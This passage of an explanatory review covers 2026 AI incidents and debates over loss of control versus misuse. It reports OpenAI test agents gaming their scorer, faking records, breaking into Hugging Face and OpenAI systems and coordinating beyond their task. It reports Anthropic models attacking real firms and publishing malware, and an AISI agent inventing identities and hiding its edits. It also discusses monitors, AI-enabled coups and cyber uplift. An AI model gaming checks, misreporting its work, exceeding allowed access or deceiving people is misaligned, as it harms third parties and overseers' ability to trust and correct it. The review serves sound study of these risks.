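The 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly before the incident. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the problems agents discussed on the board.

In less than four hours, the agents found a way to produce the hidden code for any problem without solving it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators. But the agents had read the research paper behind ExploitGym, and they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the code. They spent the next few days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. Some tried to tamper with the scorer, and others with the records of what they had done. METR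 found faked entries in about 7% of the records it examined, though all of these were small.

OpenAI had never switched on the check they were worried about. The agents could have handed in their first answers and passed.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and passwords for internal systems. OpenAI says the agents were mainly looking for answers to their problems. METR, which studied the agents' written reasoning, found that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Over the following week, agents also broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained full administrative control of a group of research computers. OpenAI says customer data wasn't affected.

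Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but then went back to its goal. Another stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. It changed its mind when a different agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, because it took the post as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few sabotaged transfers of private data.

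The group was organised, but not very well. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own problems to gather information for the rest. Others got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. The group was a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched on these problems, though many of the others may never have found the board.

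OpenAI's agents first used an improvised message board during training on 12 May, and one of the company's teams saw such activity in late May. In early July the agents crashed the shared system by overloading it. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it, incidentally wiping the board, but the people in charge didn't know about the messages or understand what they meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A security alert finally prompted an investigation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported the break-in.

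The outside investigation also has limits. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse about 1,300 very long records. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth around $400,000. They say they stand by their conclusions.

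### Breaches in other tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

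In each case, Anthropic had asked the model to break into a made-up target and told it that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a mix-up with an outside testing company. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that they had reached the real world.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. It got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

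Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software library, and 15 real computers ran it. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026, which it thought must be fake.

An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them. When it worked out that the target was real, it stopped.

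The runs at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) involved more deliberate deception. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one type of cybersecurity exercise, using seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, although most of its actions came from one persistent agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

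In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several false identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm. But AISI says that several cases came close, and that avoiding harm depended on a person being alert.

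AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It never told them to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need that instruction. It also can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

These cases differ in how far the agents disobeyed instructions. Anthropic hadn't limited where its models could look, and AISI hadn't ruled out contacting strangers, so those agents mostly did things that any sensible person would have known not to do. The clearest case of acting against instructions is the Hugging Face attack, where the agents got around controls meant to keep them apart and offline, and many wrote that they were going beyond their task.

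### Faulty tests or unintended aims

Many people blame the incidents on how companies trained and tested the models. Breakthrough Journal, the magazine of an American think tank known for its optimism about technology, argues that OpenAI's training rewarded cheating that nobody had caught, so the models learned to cheat. It argues that OpenAI then gave them impossible problems and huge amounts of computing power in a poorly secured environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. On this view, the agents were applying tricks they had learned, and there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in any model on sale with reasonable safeguards.

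OpenAI's own follow-up tests support much of this. OpenAI found that agents on ExploitGym could become more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI has automatic monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

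Anthropic likewise calls its three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, the harness being the software around the model. It says no model in those runs was pursuing its own goal. Fortune (2026) quotes an employee of Hugging Face, a victim of the July attack, who worked on the company's investigation and said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it had been exploring what it could do, somewhat cautiously.

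But AISI concludes that faulty prompts do "not fully explain" what happened. Some of its agents had a faulty prompt that led them to believe they couldn't finish the exercise within the rules. Others had all the instructions they needed and still targeted real people.

Others see the incidents as early examples of what people worried about loss of control have predicted. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of them knew it was outside their task. In a small, real example of instrumental convergence, some also stopped working on their own problems and collected passwords and access that might help the group.

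The two explanations are more compatible than they sound, because Carlsmith expected flawed scoring in training to be one source of unintended aims. OpenAI found that complicated cheating and unauthorised messages both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that the training had reinforced some of the cheating. If flawed training explains the attack, one of the theory's main premises held in that case.

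*Breakthrough Journal* also objects that "misalignment" is an incoherent idea, because people use it both for a model that follows an order to make a bioweapon and for one that ignores orders and hacks a website. This is a fair complaint about how people use the word, but the idea is coherent if the first case is called misuse and only the second is called misalignment.

The incidents give much less support to the rest of the theory. The agents were trying to pass a test. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than an automatic scorer, and nobody has found an agent that was behaving well while it waited for a chance to take over. Security expert Bruce Schneier makes a more modest comparison in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), calling what the AISI agents did "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who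 grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

Still, the agents' limited aims aren't very reassuring. Grace argued that only long-term aims give a system much reason to seek power. These agents' aims would last a few days at most, yet hundreds of the agents broke into a company.

The most important question for the future is whether better training and safeguards will keep working as models improve. The newest of Anthropic's three models was the only one that stopped when it realised its target was real. This is a hopeful sign, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from three isolated cases. However, OpenAI reports that its models' ways of cheating have become more complex as the models have become more capable. Neither company has yet shown which trend will prove stronger.

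### How strong the evidence is

In an October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues rate the overall case for loss of control as "weakly plausible". The rating grades the evidence and doesn't estimate how likely the danger is. The lead researcher works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, so the cautious verdict doesn't come from people hoping to dismiss the danger. The team chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

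The broadest evidence is on strategic deception, where a model deliberately creates a false belief to get something. Uuk and colleagues made seven assessments of studies on it. They judged the evidence to be weak support in four, too flawed to count for much in two, and evidence against it in one. Most of the studies had told the models to pursue some goal at all costs, or had strongly nudged them towards deception, so they don't show whether a model would deceive anyone without that push.

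Only two studies looked at whether models can copy themselves and keep running without help, and their results conflicted. One found that models could copy themselves, and the other found that they still fell short on some of the skills they would need in the real world.

The ratings depend on how strictly the reader judges the evidence. A stricter reader would still see it leaning towards danger for strategic deception, but for no other property. A more generous reader would find strong evidence both for strategic deception and for models' ability to act on their own over long tasks.

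The review doesn't include any of the 2026 incidents. They involved real servers and people, so they partly fill the review's largest gap, the lack of realistic settings. But they are weak evidence in other ways, because they weren't controlled experiments, many of the agents may have thought they were in a simulation, and nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

### How far this is from losing control for good

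Uuk and colleagues describe a scale with three levels. In a "deviation", the harm is small and easy to stop. In "bounded" loss of control, the harm is serious but people can still stop it. In "strict" loss of control, the harm is serious and very hard to stop. AISI's runs were clearly deviations. The Hugging Face attack was more serious, perhaps close to bounded, but far from strict.

In every case, people could end the episode by switching something off. AISI shut down all its runs within an hour of the first alert. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. OpenAI's agents ran for much longer, but OpenAI could still lock the main model away. It describes no case of a model moving itself to computers the company couldn't reach. To cause a lasting loss of control, the agents would have needed to keep running after their developer tried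 to stop them, pay for their own computing, and resist everyone who then came looking for them.

METR assessed this kind of danger shortly before the incidents, with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. The July attack fits that judgement well.

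Carlsmith hoped that early failures would serve as warnings. At OpenAI, the small failures in May and June changed little, but after the large one, the company paused some of the training for its newest models, put its biggest planned training run on hold, and began to require monitoring of tests like the one that went wrong. If there is a severe alert, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

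## The case that people misusing AI are the main danger

In all of the 2026 incidents, people had set up the tests, and people had left safeguards off or configured them badly. Anyone who sees AI as a tool will consider this human role the most important fact about the incidents. On this view, a model's aims come from whoever builds or uses it. Plenty of people already want to do serious harm, while a machine that wants to take over is still hypothetical. Companies, courts and governments can control AI much as they control other dangerous technologies, and they will have many chances to intervene before anything irreversible happens.

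### AI as a normal technology

The fullest statement of this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people research them. But he and Kapoor claim that people can stay in control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

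Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A brilliant model that can only send text to one office has little power. Bostrom and others expect very capable systems to gain power and look for ways to make them use it well, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent them from gaining it.

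Much of this is ordinary engineering. A company that uses an agent to pay its bills can give the agent access to a single account, cap each payment, and freeze the account automatically if spending jumps. A person only has to review the unusual cases. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because people would soon start clicking "yes" without reading, or the company would lose business to competitors that didn't require approval.

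They expect most companies to want such controls, since an unreliable agent costs money. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and did well. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They also give social media as a counterexample. Its companies arguably neglected the harm their recommendation algorithms do, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove what caused the harm.

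The argument also depends on people with AI tools staying roughly as capable as AI on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, any control that relies on a person's judgement becomes much weaker, because the system could change that person's mind.

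Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They think it is similar to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. This sense of "speculative" is useful, but it doesn't make the risk small, and astronomers had good reason to keep watching YR4 until they knew whether it would hit.

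Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger mainly because organisations test a system before they trust it with anything important. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. This is a good answer to the worry about systems that take orders too literally, but a much weaker one to the worry about a system that behaves well to pass the test. They regard that as an engineering problem too, because developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to catch it lying.

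In a follow-up, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to what could go wrong before a model's release, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at skills like hacking. But they think known controls would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, since the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and were discovered while still far from doing serious harm.

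This is a reasonable defence, but it gives up some of the original claim. The 2025 essay expressed confidence that companies would have good reasons to keep AI under control. The follow-up calls control an unsolved problem and says that control will keep up with better agents only if companies invest enough in it. Someone could agree with the follow-up and still fear that companies will invest too little.

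*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, objects instead that even if AI changes the world gradually, as electricity did, that doesn't show AI is only a tool.

### People who want to do harm

Some people would like to kill on an enormous scale. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders first predicted the apocalypse, then tried to start it. They made the nerve gas sarin, and one historian writes that police found enough of it to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. It had the intent and much of the material but not much skill, which AI might provide to a similar group.

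Nobody has found comparable evidence of rogue AI, such as a system making long-term plans to overthrow humanity. *Breakthrough Journal* adds that software doesn't need to be autonomous, let alone self-aware, to do terrible damage. Armies are already building autonomous weapons, so a system that kills people may be doing what its owner wants.

*Breakthrough Journal* also argues that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, because a nuclear war would be unthinkable even if it left survivors. This is true, but it weakens the comparison with loss of control, which could be permanent. Misuse is the more certain danger because malicious people exist, but that doesn't make it the danger most likely to ruin humanity's future.

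Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this can never be the main defence, because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A thief might ask a model to summarise a woman's public posts, then write her a friendly email about a conference she just attended. A salesman might ask for the same two things, and only the thief knows that the email will link to a page that steals her password. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most of the effort into protecting the systems an attack has to get through, for example with better email filters and browsers that block fake websites. They also want better checks on people who order materials that could be used to make biological weapons.

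### Restricting access or building resilience

Another response to misuse is to keep dangerous models away from most people. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, after the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from attacks, whoever carries them out.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. It sees no such bottleneck for AI, because the basic methods are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to restrict those downloads and decide which new models companies could release. Even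 then, one discovery that made training much cheaper could undo the effort.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help with a particular attack, not the best one in the world. That ability may be very expensive at first, but it soon gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking.

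A short delay can still be worth having. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, but they don't want to rely on a barrier that they expect to fail.

Kapoor and Narayanan's model for resilience is computer security. When malicious programs spread across the early internet and did billions of dollars of damage, governments didn't ban people from owning computers. Software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their code automatically and got better at sending out fixes. Programs that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems best. The change was painful, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Many hospitals, schools and power grids are still poorly defended. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede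 that resilience needs many public bodies to work well together, and the US government isn't known for that kind of coordination.

The precedent is less comforting for disease. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus could also help develop a vaccine. But someone has to test the vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of people, while the virus spreads by itself.

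Restricting access to AI can also create a danger, because it gives power to whoever decides who gets it. If only a few companies may build advanced models, they face less competition, and the government that licenses them gains a say over what people can research and publish. Ordinary defenders also lose useful tools, even though a determined enemy can train its own. TVW reports that LeCun thinks "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will come to filter most of the information people receive. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) also calls concentrated power the greatest risk, and he wants competing AI systems to check one another.

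In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu notes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. But this doesn't show that spreading a weapon widely makes it safer. As Nielsen says, the world can perhaps avoid nuclear war with fewer than ten nuclear powers, but not with thousands of rogue nuclear groups.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit a dilemma. If AI is a tool, making it widely available protects people from monopolies and tyrants. If it isn't, the same policy could release something that nobody can stop. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a model could pose a serious extinction risk by itself. So evidence about misuse alone isn't enough to decide whether to make AI widely available.

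### Three arguments for worrying less about rogue AI

Critics of the focus on rogue AI mostly make their case in newspapers and interviews, so philosophers have rarely examined it closely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out three of the critics' arguments as premises and conclusions.

The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI does now. Such talk supposedly attracts investment to AI companies, lets their executives dominate the debate, and gets politicians to think about the future. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024 California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks, which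 is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

A better version of the distraction argument comes from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They think some research on rogue AI is worthwhile, but they don't want it to be a global priority, because governments can pass only so many laws and people can attend to only so many problems. They compare rogue AI to a large asteroid strike, which could wipe out humanity but gets little money because it is so unlikely. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. Cleaning biased material out of a model's training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent a takeover. But limited attention is a reason to neglect rogue AI only if the danger is very unlikely, and the distraction argument can't show that.

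According to the argument from human frailty, AI threatens humanity only when people are careless, foolish or malicious. Since there are already good reasons to guard against these failings, the argument goes, there should be little need for separate work on AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues accept that fixing familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks, but they object that the first claim depends on what counts as a failing. If every decision that ends badly counts, such as trusting an AI system that seemed safe, then the claim is true of any technology and doesn't help people decide what to do. If the term means something narrower, a disaster could happen without any failing, for example because researchers who each behaved sensibly produced results that were dangerous in combination.

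The attack on Hugging Face shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. OpenAI's staff made several familiar mistakes, like overlooking warnings, but they could only have known which warnings mattered if someone had already studied how agents might get out of control.

The checkpoints argument is that people will have many opportunities to prevent a takeover. Pinker says the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Richards and colleagues list later opportunities. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligent system would have a reason to keep humanity alive. It could do without people only if the whole economy were automated, from mining to chip-making, and robots are improving much more slowly than software. It would also need access to weapons, which governments could refuse to give it.

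Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would stop a superintelligence, which they argue could make money on the financial markets, trick people into helping it, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. This reply is convincing for a system that is better than people at practically everything, but mostly because of that definition. A system that was superb at hacking but mediocre at everything else would still need people to run the power stations.

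A bigger problem with the idea that dependence would protect humanity is that if AI systems needed human workers, they would have a reason not to kill them but no reason to leave them in charge. A farmer depends on his cows and keeps them alive, but they don't run the farm. Losing control for good would be an existential catastrophe for humanity even if everyone survived.

Swoboda and colleagues think the earlier checkpoint, before anyone builds a superintelligence, is more promising. To use it, people would have to recognise that a system was about to become dangerous and agree to stop. They are pessimistic about this because no leading company joined the pause in AI development that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. OpenAI halted some of its training in 2026, but only after the attack on Hugging Face.

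### Why rejecting rogue AI doesn't remove the risk

Nielsen thinks both sides pay too much attention to whether AI will get out of control. In a 2025 talk, he argued that the real danger is the power that very advanced AI would give to whoever uses it. If a group like Aum Shinrikyo had help from a system more capable than any human scientist, it wouldn't matter whether the system had aims of its own.

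Nielsen's argument rests on what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, that some undiscovered technology may be cheap, easy to make and able to kill most of humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". None is known today, but one candidate is "mirror" bacteria, built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Some scientists fear these could get past the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and several who were working towards them have publicly stopped. AI that speeds up all of science might find a recipe for ruin centuries sooner than people would on their own.

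He doesn't expect safety training to prevent this. Some developers will leave it out because they want a model that answers every question, and people can undo it in models they have downloaded.

If Nielsen is right, AI could be an existential risk even if the idea of rogue AI is absurd. His argument assumes that there is a recipe to find and that defences won't improve as quickly as attacks, and nobody knows whether either assumption is true.

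Nielsen even says that work on alignment may do more harm than good, because it makes advanced AI easier to sell and so speeds up its arrival. Readers who commented on the talk had two good replies. The first is that developers might be able to align a very capable system so firmly that it refused to develop technologies society couldn't handle. The second is that AI systems that already ran robots and infrastructure could overpower people without any secret recipe. Whether people can control AI therefore matters more than Nielsen suggests, including for preventing misuse.

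Misuse and loss of control can also lead to each other. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* points out that an unreliable system can do major harm if people give it access, authority and too little supervision. A criminal who tells an agent to spread may be unable to call it back, and a general might let AI choose targets because the enemy's AI is faster than any human officer. People have already been willing to hand over decisions of that size. Nielsen notes that the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to launch its nuclear missiles automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

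### Using AI to seize power

Seizing power is the form of misuse that leads most directly to permanent harm, because humanity may be able to recover from a terrorist attack that kills a million people but not from a dictator whom nobody can ever remove. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a British research group, examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

People who see misuse as the main danger point out that nobody has ever been able to seize a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd and officials who will carry out his orders, and many coups have failed because those people refused. If AI systems could do their jobs, he would no longer need their consent.

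Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed every safety test and later obeyed their maker instead of the government. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use those systems' skill at hacking, strategy and weapons design to overpower everyone else.

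All three depend on AI that is far more capable and more widely trusted than today's, and a government could refuse to let machines replace its army. But if the coup succeeded, the usual ways dictatorships end might stop working. Machine guards wouldn't change sides, and a general strike would achieve little if machines also did the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the concentration of power very seriously, but they consider it unlikely to be existential. They also leave military AI out of their essay, because it involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. Armed force decides most coups, so this omission leaves a large gap in their assessment of whether misuse could do permanent harm. Swoboda and colleagues miss the problem because they count only human extinction as existential.

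The threat of a coup strengthens the case against letting a few people control the best AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They also want experts to check AI systems for secret loyalties, because resilience and wide access wouldn't be enough. This is much the same job as checking for hidden aims that nobody intended.

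## How much AI helps biological and cyber attackers, and whether they could end civilisation

Aum Shinrikyo lacked skill, and whether AI could have supplied it is a question about "uplift", the difference AI makes to an attacker's chance of success compared with the other tools available. If 2 in 100 such groups would succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 3 in 100 would succeed if they also had AI, the uplift is one extra success per 100 groups, or 1.5 times as many successes.

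A dangerous-sounding answer from a chatbot doesn't by itself show that AI helped an attacker, who might have found the same information in a library. But even a little help matters if many more people start attempting attacks.

### What the tests measure

Researchers often begin by testing a model on questions that experts wrote. A high score shows that the model can answer an expert's questions well. But a beginner may not know what to ask, may not notice when an answer is wrong, and may ruin the experiment through clumsiness even with good answers.

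A novice trial measures uplift more directly. Researchers give one group of beginners AI and the internet, and another only the internet, then compare how many in each group succeed. But a trial takes months, and developers usually release better models before the results come out.

Developers also set thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. A company may treat a model as having crossed a threshold simply because it can't rule out the danger, so that decision doesn't prove the model would help a real attacker.

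In its 2026 system cards, the safety reports published with its models, Anthropic assesses help with known chemical and biological weapons separately from help with new ones. In June, it said that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for new weapons. The distinction matters for existential risk because humanity has already survived every known disease.

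### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on beginners comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. A random half could use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other half had only the internet. Neither group got any teaching beyond training in safety and AI use.

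Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main series of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group got further on most individual steps but wasn't significantly more likely to finish. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

Those numbers are too small to show that AI is useless. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had sized the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group to finish. They calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

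The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial ended. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made success about a quarter less likely, or more than two and a half times as likely. The trial is decent evidence against a tenfold uplift from the AI models tested, but it can't distinguish a modest uplift from none.

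A real attacker would also face obstacles that the trial left out. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting attention, and then combine the tasks into one process.

### Whether newer models would help more

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", which people pick up by practising and can't easily get from text. If so, a cleverer chatbot wouldn't help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that bad advice was also a large part of the problem.

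One task began with a choice people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (about 21%) finished the task, which made the hands-on work look very hard. But many of the 56 had asked for several options and then used the wrong one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, so the hands-on work may have been much less of a barrier than it seemed.

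They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the trial, and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason not to treat a null result from 2025 as reassurance about the models of late 2026. It doesn't show that beginners would now succeed, though, because someone with a correct plan can still fail at the lab work.

AISI has reported larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. This is compatible with the trial, because writing a plan is only part of recreating a virus.

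Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is poor protection, because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, says AI can amplify existing expertise without removing the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. Experts in the same article consider organisations that already have laboratories the more immediate risk. If they are right, a trial on undergraduates does not test the users who matter most.

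Real cases provide little evidence of how much AI helps attackers. Digi24 describes five cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some found ways around its restrictions. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so it can be hard to tell from a conversation what someone intends. In India, police investigated a doctor and others who had allegedly used chatbots to research a poison, but it isn't clear whether the answers helped them.

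### Attacks on computers

In contrast to biological attacks, there are many real computer attacks to study and many tests of what models can do alone, but much less evidence from controlled comparisons between people with AI and people without it.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude carried out most of the attack work, while people made a few important decisions, and the hackers got into a few of the targets. Claude also sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work.

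A year later, people could download software that did much the same. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes an FBI alert of 13 November 2026 about ARTEX, a free program that uses language models to run attacks. Some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The FBI says ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once. In South Korea, attackers used it to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

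Governments are among the victims. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) describes an attack that reportedly disrupted the Commission's payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data. Canada said on 30 November that AI-powered attacks had probably hit its networks. Daily Sabah's *Canada says govt networks likely hit by AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the targets included a portal for import and export permits.

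Some of these attackers would probably have succeeded with older tools, so the attacks don't show how much AI helped. But the speed of the attacks and the number of simultaneous targets suggest that AI is saving attackers a lot of labour.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates how quickly models are improving at hacking. It tracks the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had changed the estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the slower rate would produce an eightfold increase and the faster one about a 34-fold increase. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

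The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not use them to measure its limit. AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task, which makes results easier to compare across years but understates what the newest models can do.

AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One is small and weakly defended, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. A later version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts.

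By December 2026, AISI had a much harder network called Zero Energy, which it had spent five months building and which had stronger security and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

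However, that network had only automatic protection, with no staff watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the usual Windows defences. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

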